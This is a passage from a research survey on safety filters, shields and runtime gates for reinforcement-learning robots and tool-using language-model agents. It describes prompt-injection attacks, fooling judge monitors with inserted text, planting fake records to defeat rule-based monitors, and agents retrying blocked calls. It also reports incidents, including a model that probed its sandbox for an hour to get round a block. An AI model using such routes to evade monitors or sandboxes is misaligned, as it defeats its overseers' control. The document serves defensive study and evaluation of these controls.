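Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts requests, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it does not.

Here Q(s, a, refuse) is the return that the original goal would give an agent that takes action a and refuses any shutdown request, and δ is a small bonus. The agent aims only for this immediate reward. With the scores above, the direct route is worth 42 + δ if the agent accepts shutdown requests and 42 if it refuses them, while the detour is worth at most 38 + δ. The agent therefore takes the direct route and accepts shutdown.

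In Hudson's gridworld experiments, agents trained the standard way avoided shutdown, while agents trained with the new reward accepted it. The new reward does not discourage agents from blocking shutdown when doing so carries no penalty, so Hudson advises designers to attach at least a small penalty to any interference.

### Removing the shield

Recent experiments on shields mostly involve robots, and robotics researchers usually call a shield a safety filter. The learners are neural networks, so these experiments are closer to current practice than the gridworlds. They also test a simpler kind of dependence, in which the agent never learns to manage without the filter, rather than learning to outwit it.

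Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. During training, a filter could correct the robot's velocity, a penalty could reduce its reward when it proposed something unsafe, or both could apply. They then tested the policies in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
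|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse without it than a policy that had never had one. A likely reason is that the filter turns many different proposals into the same safe movement. These proposals all earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the ones that would be safe without the filter.

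The penalty removes most of this dependence. Without the filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did only 0.8 percentage points better than the one trained with the penalty alone, a difference within the sampling error for 1,000 layouts. It appears to have learned its caution mainly from the penalty. Yang and colleagues give one success rate for each method and no spread across training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. They also trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty, and it climbed real stairs 30 centimetres high without a filter.

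A drone experiment shows how much the size of the penalty matters. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off |
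|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The weight that gave the best return with the filter on left the drone almost unable to follow the path with the filter off. A weight of 10 prevented this on average, but its results varied much more with the filter off than on.

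Without the filter, every version of the drone broke the limits on position, speed or angle, even when it earned a good return, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations. With the filter on, none of them broke a limit in the tests. An owner who removed the filter because the drone still flew well would therefore lose that protection.

When a filter intervenes less over time, this is weak evidence that the agent no longer needs it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car's steering plans heavily early in training and much less later. This is evidence against the agent growing more reliant on the filter, but the comparison covers only three training episodes, all with the filter in place.

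Penalising corrections is safer for these robots than it might be for other agents. The filter in CBF-RL uses the positions of the robot and the obstacles, so the robot can avoid a correction only by proposing a safe movement. Suppose instead that a gate blocks an agent's messages when it detects confidential data, and that the agent is penalised for each block. The agent could avoid the penalty by leaving out the data, but it could do so equally well by using wording that the gate does not detect.

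### Adding the shield only at deployment

If an owner trains an agent without a filter and adds one later, the agent will keep proposing actions that the filter corrects. In the drone experiment, adding the filter to a policy trained without safeguards cut its return from 222 to 200. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the path crossed limits that the filter enforced. Training with the filter raised the return to 214.

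The disadvantage can be greater when an opponent is trying to exploit the agent. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a game between two four-legged robots on a field about five metres long. In one version, an attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained one set of policies with a filter and four others without it, using established methods to discourage unsafe behaviour in those four. They then tested the four with and without the same filter.

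In the attack-and-defence game, the policies trained with the filter won 77.5% of their matches. The best policy trained without it won 68.1% of its matches, but only 46.0% once the filter was added. Two others also won less often with the filter, while the weakest improved from 22.3% to 30.6%. In a symmetric version of the game, adding the filter made the policies trained without it safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points.

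Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states, so the filter keeps interrupting their play. Policies trained with it learned tactics to avoid unnecessary corrections. They were also much harder to exploit in the symmetric game, where the strongest opponent tested beat them by a net 11% of matches, compared with 54% to 75% for the other policies.

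In this game, the owner wants the agent to learn to work around the filter's interventions, because the winning tactics are also safe. The same training would give an agent with a harmful goal just as much practice at finding the best plan the filter allows.

Keeping the same filter on throughout need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could make a failure unavoidable and leaves all others unchanged. If an agent learns the best policy with such a filter in place, the policy and filter together earn as much reward as the best policy that is safe without a filter.

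The experiments used a simulated car with two tasks and five training runs per method. One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre before it allowed each action, and the car never hit an obstacle or crossed a wall in training. A second filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred under either of the two methods without a filter. With either filter, the car's final return matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

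Small grid problems gave similar results. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With a shield, it reached high rewards early in training with few accidents. Without one, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Neither this comparison nor the car experiment tested how agents trained with a shield would behave without it.

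### Shields that make mistakes

An agent can gain by moving to a lenient state, where the shield stops fewer unsafe actions. A perfect shield has no lenient states because it stops every unsafe action in every state. The clearest demonstrations of agents making such moves are still Langlois and Everitt's small problems, which were designed to include lenient states.

The same opportunity can arise by accident when a shield learns its own rule. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to stay safe. The shield estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy then takes over. It allows the action if this probability is below a threshold, which shrinks over time so that total risk stays within a fixed budget.

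Their safety guarantee requires the shield to check this condition correctly. When a learned estimate is too low, the shield is too lenient, and a task policy that maximizes only reward has an incentive to keep proposing a high-reward action that the shield wrongly allows. Unsafe outcomes can correct the estimate, but only after they happen. In their experiments with neural networks, the method reliably reduced violations, but this result doesn't show whether the remaining violations clustered where the shield was too lenient.

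A learned shield can also be too strict. If it blocks a harmless action, the agent never takes it, so the shield gets no evidence that the action is harmless. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps updating its shield from new data, so it has to let the agent explore beyond the actions the shield currently allows. This improves the shield's model but reduces safety somewhat.

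Whether an agent learns to seek out lenient states may also depend on whether its training data record the proposed or the executed action, as in Langlois and Everitt's analysis of Q-learning. Researchers who train agents under shields differ on which to record. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the system executes a safe fallback but stores the unsafe proposal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the executed action to train the part of the learner that estimates values. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that algorithms that learn only from their current policy must store the proposal, while others can store either action.

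If the analysis carries over from small tables of values to neural networks, storing the proposed action, but not the executed one, gives an agent a reason to go where the shield is lenient.

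## Measurements on tool-using language-model agents

The shielded robots learned over many training episodes, but a language-model agent can react to a gate within a single task, because it reads each refusal as text and can then propose something else. The agent may propose a forbidden call because an outsider planted an instruction in a document it read, because it is trying again after a refusal, or because it knew the rule from the start and planned around it. Most published measurements concern planted instructions, where the goal is the outsider's and the agent may not know about the gate.

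### Between the model and its tools

The agent is a language model inside an ordinary program. The model receives a list of tools, such as one that looks up an order, and calls a tool by writing its name and arguments. A gate checks each call before the program runs it. If the gate allows the call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. If the gate blocks it, the model receives a refusal instead and continues from there.

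A rule-based gate bases its decision on the call, the record of earlier calls, and data such as the shop's order database. The same inputs always lead to the same decision. Other gates use a judge, a second language model that reads a description of the call and returns a score. The gate blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold. A judge can assess things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether an email contains personal data, but it makes mistakes, and the text it reads can mislead it.

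Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a rule-based system called Agent-C. In one of their examples, a shop's agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order. Agent-C permits the lookup only if

- an earlier call searched for the customer by email and found someone,
- that person owns the order, and
- the order exists.

In one test case, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number, and the model immediately proposed to look up the order. Agent-C rejected the call because the trace contained no earlier identification. It permitted the same lookup once the model had identified the owner. An agent guarded by a judge looked up the order at once and disclosed its details to someone it had not identified.

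After rejecting a call, Agent-C penalizes that call and samples from the model again until it gets a compliant one or runs out of retries. This search is meant to find a permitted call that is nearly as likely under the model as its first choice. It works well for a helpful agent. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the encoded policy in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C and 100% with it, and the share of tasks it completed while complying rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. But if an agent had a harmful goal, the same search could help it find a permitted way to achieve it.

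A history-dependent rule also needs a history that the agent cannot fake. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the customer has to confirm on a trusted screen, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by writing that the customer has agreed. Each confirmation covers one exact proposal in one state of the database, and the agent can use it only once. This prevents the agent from getting approval for a harmless exchange and using it for a different one, though the agent might still mislead the customer about what they are confirming.

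### Rule-based gates and completed tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Without a gate, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the encoded policy forbade, and with the gate they carried out none. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 68.9% with it, or 70.9% if each refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint.

A language model then checked the agents' executed calls against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the gate and 5.6% with it. Some of the remaining flags may be the model's mistakes, and others may concern requirements that the encoded policy left out.

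A gate can also increase the number of tasks an agent completes. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, some tools accept any well-formed call, so an agent can cancel a ticket against the airline's policy without getting an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four gates that check such calls against the database. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second, larger set of runs showed almost the same gain. One gate, which stops ineligible cancellations, produced nearly all of the improvement and was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

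If one of these gates crashes, the program lets the call through, whereas Sankar and colleagues' gate blocks any call it cannot evaluate. Letting calls through avoids needless refusals when crashes are accidental. But a strategic agent could look for arguments that crash the gate.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, found that the benefit of a gate depends on the agent. A gate based on the airline policy raised the success rate of a 235-billion-parameter model from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, where the gate relied on free text to determine whether a task was due, the smaller model did worse with the gate than with no help.

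In their main test, an agent must carry out a project's steps in a permitted order and repeat a step only when told to. With their gate in place, a program with no memory that attempted every requested step would score 99%. A high score with a gate therefore doesn't show that the agent would follow the rules without one. The same is true of the robot that Yang and colleagues trained with only a filter.

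Combining many rules can make a gate too strict. In *MetaAct* (2026), a single set of rules blocked 35% of an agent's actions. Combined sets of up to about 33 rules blocked 51% when the rules applied to overlapping situations.

### 949 episodes with and without a judge

Ray measured how judges perform while an agent is running. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which an outsider hides an instruction in material the agent reads. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instruction. The agent was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Ray ran the same 949 episodes without a gate, with a gate that used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, and with a gate that used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge.

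| Condition | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| Gate with the 3-billion judge | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| Gate with the 7-billion judge | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

The overall attack rates are low partly because 560 of the episodes were office tasks in which no attack succeeded, even without a gate. In the other 389 episodes, the rate was 11.6% without a gate, 1.0% with the stricter gate and 7.7% with the more lenient one. The stricter gate also blocked 85% of calls in the office tasks and reduced the share of those tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%.

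The more lenient gate's overall effect could be due to chance, but it clearly reduced successful attacks in the Slack tasks, from 25 to 11 of 105. The two gates used different thresholds, so the results do not show that smaller judges are better.

Another of Ray's tests suggests that the stricter gate succeeded mainly by blocking most calls. The judges scored 123 pairs of identical calls, with the instruction coming from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. The 3-billion-parameter judge gave the untrusted version a higher score in 15 pairs and the same score in the other 108. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored the untrusted version higher in 116 pairs.

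Ray then reran the 389 banking, Slack and travel episodes and compared the outcomes case by case:

| Gate | Attack succeeded only without the gate | Attack succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3-billion judge | 34 | 5 |
| 7-billion judge | 29 | 22 |

The more lenient gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. The totals alone would show only a net reduction of seven. A refusal can put the agent on a path to the outsider's goal.

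Some of these differences may be random. Ray used settings meant to make the models' output repeatable, but the totals still changed between runs. Without a gate, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the main experiment and 38 in the rerun. With the stricter gate, successful attacks rose from 4 to 9. Comparing two ungated runs case by case would show how many disagreements to expect by chance.

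The results describe these two gates and one small, older agent, not the best possible gate.

### When an outsider can manipulate the judge's input

An owner can choose a judge's threshold by testing it on known violations. Suppose an episode has H steps and the owner accepts a probability δ that at least one violation gets through. Ray's method sets the threshold so that the judge misses each violation with probability at most δ/H, which adds up to at most δ over H steps. The guarantee depends on violations during deployment resembling the ones in the test.

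An adversary can break that assumption by changing the text the judge reads without changing the action itself. Ray considers an adversary who knows the judge's scoring method and threshold and can change the text by at most some amount ρ. Let η̄(ρ) be the largest increase in the probability of a miss that such a change can cause at any threshold. Each step then has a miss probability of at most δ/H + η̄(ρ), so

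P(unsafe episode) ≤ min{1, δ + H η̄(ρ)}.

For example, suppose an episode has 20 steps and the owner accepts a total risk of 5%, or 0.25% per step. If manipulation adds at most 2 percentage points per step, the bound on total risk rises from 5% to 45%. If it can add 5 points, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The actual risk can come close to the 45% bound. If all 20 steps are violations and the judge misses each independently with probability 2.25%, the chance that at least one gets through is about 37%.

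The owner can restore the original guarantee by lowering the permitted miss rate per step to δ/H − η̄(ρ). In the example, this works only if manipulation adds less than 0.25 points. The owner also needs a proven upper limit on the effect of manipulation, because the worst effect observed in a few trial attacks is only a lower limit.

Ray tested one short, fixed insertion on 11 judges, using 35 violating instructions from AgentDojo. For eight judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, more than sampling error could explain. The 3-billion-parameter judge went from missing 14% of violations to missing 60%, and the 7-billion-parameter judge from 26% to 74%. Results for the other three were inconclusive, though two of them, both Claude models, missed fewer violations after the insertion. A 20-point increase is enough to make the bound useless for episodes of five or more steps when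 δ is 5%.

The judges in this test read isolated instructions, so the test doesn't show how many of the 949 episodes would have ended differently. The insertion cannot affect a rule such as a spending cap, because a gate that enforces the cap checks the amount and the recipient rather than the manipulated text.

### Replaying recorded attacks

A rule-based gate can still be vulnerable if an outsider can write to the history it reads. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Rather than run an agent, they fed recorded tool calls from AgentDojo and another benchmark, STAC, to an existing monitor. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a chain of individually harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful final step. These chains resemble history steering, although an attacker designed them rather than the agent.

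The monitor used five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. The rules flagged the following runs:

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
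| STAC attacks, at the harmful final step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

These figures are weak evidence about history-dependent rules, because the recordings contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later turn in which to approve a payment, so a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. In STAC, the rules gave a warning before the final step in only 57 of the 483 attacks.

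Kekatos and colleagues also tested a history-based rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared in earlier account records. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule cut the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but it also cut the share of successful attacks flagged from 79% to 70%.

An outsider could defeat this rule by planting one line that looked like an account record. This changed the verdict in 94% of the 403 attack runs that the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a payee only if one of the agent's own lookups had returned the name. The same planted lines no longer worked, and the rule's other results stayed the same.

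The new rule protects against an outsider who can plant text but cannot call tools. A strategic agent can make its own lookups, and if it can also add contacts, it could add the payee, look up the new entry and then send the money. Kekatos and colleagues suggest trusting only contacts that existed before the session began, which would prevent this. They could not test the idea because the recordings do not identify sessions.

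As with Ray's systems A and B, recordings made without this monitor also cannot show how the agent would have responded to a block. It might have stopped, asked the user for approval or tried another tool. A flag therefore does not establish that the monitor would have prevented an attack or, in a harmless run, that the user's task would have failed. An agent that knew the rules might also have acted differently from the start.

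### Permitted tools used in forbidden ways

A gate that checks only which tool an agent uses will miss many violations. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built PolicyGym, a test set in which every violation uses a permitted tool. For example, an agent may propose a transfer above the policy's $500 limit. Other cases involve backdated entries or another person's records.

One language model wrote requests designed to produce violations, and another, Claude Sonnet 5, proposed the calls. Shang and colleagues compared putting the policy in the agent's instructions with using a separate guard model, which they had trained for ten rounds. The main test has 535 episodes with violations and 535 without:

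| Setting | Violation episodes in which a violation went through | Harmless episodes refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its instructions | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Trained guard | 8.2% | 7.5% |

On a second set of scenarios, unlike those used in training, the agent with the policy failed to stop 13.2% of violation episodes and the guard failed to stop 7.9%. These rates are not fully comparable because the agent with the policy could revise its actions, while the guard judged a fixed list of calls from an agent that had not received the policy. The guard was therefore never tested against an agent that knew the policy or changed its proposal after a block.

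Shang and colleagues trained the guard against an attacker that received new strategies between rounds, based on earlier results. This reduced successful attacks on the final guard by 24% compared with training on a fixed set of strategies, but the guard also blocked slightly more harmless episodes.

Every violation in PolicyGym is visible in a single call, so the benchmark does not test history steering, such as splitting a large transfer into smaller, permitted ones.

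### Trying again after a refusal

Many systems encourage an agent to continue after a refusal. *Sapien* (2026) describes a gate that returns each denial to the agent so that the agent can correct itself. When Sankar and colleagues named the broken rule and added a hint, agents recovered 48 actions after a denial, up from 34, and repeated fewer blocked calls. A strategic agent would learn from the same information which condition it needs to satisfy.

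Repeated attempts at a blocked action are weak evidence of strategy, because a model may be unable to apply the rule. *MetaAct* tested this in SciWorld, a simulated science environment. When the gate blocked an action, the agent received the exact rule it had broken and two more attempts. In most cases it still did not correct the action.

In 2026, OpenAI described more determined behaviour in a model that it had tested internally on long tasks. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on Slack, but the model followed a benchmark's public instructions and tried to submit them outside the company. The sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and made the submission. OpenAI withdrew access to the model, added new tests, retrained it and rebuilt parts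 of its monitoring before allowing limited use again.

This is clear evidence of persistence after a block. The model found a way around the sandbox, so complete mediation did not hold. The account does not show that the model anticipated the block or chose its earlier steps to avoid it. It is also a single case that the developer chose to publish, so it cannot show how often such behaviour occurs. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days, because it does not reveal what the whole sequence is meant to achieve.

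### Incidents in which the isolation had failed

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Although these cases are among the best-known incidents of 2026, they are not examples of an agent defeating a monitor. The barrier that the testers relied on was missing, so the models did not have to anticipate or get around it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real.

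Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates these cases from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions, but it had internet access by design, so the isolation had not failed. The unauthorised actions alone do not show that the model planned around a monitor.

The cases also show the limits of reviewing transcripts afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case. A later search of 481 million found no others.

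### Planning around a known rule

To measure history steering directly, an experimenter would give agents a goal that a rule obstructs, leave a permitted route to that goal, and compare agents that know the rule in advance with agents that do not. None of the measurements above has this design.

The closest evidence suggests that agents comply. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports 840 runs of two GPT-5.6 models on office tasks in which one tool was forbidden. The models never used the forbidden tool. In 30 runs, an agent with an unfinished item received a message saying that using the tool would count towards its target, and it set the item aside every time.

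The temptation was mild, and 30 runs without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 10%, even if the runs were independent. The study also counted only uses of the forbidden tool, so an agent that reached a forbidden outcome through permitted tools would have passed.
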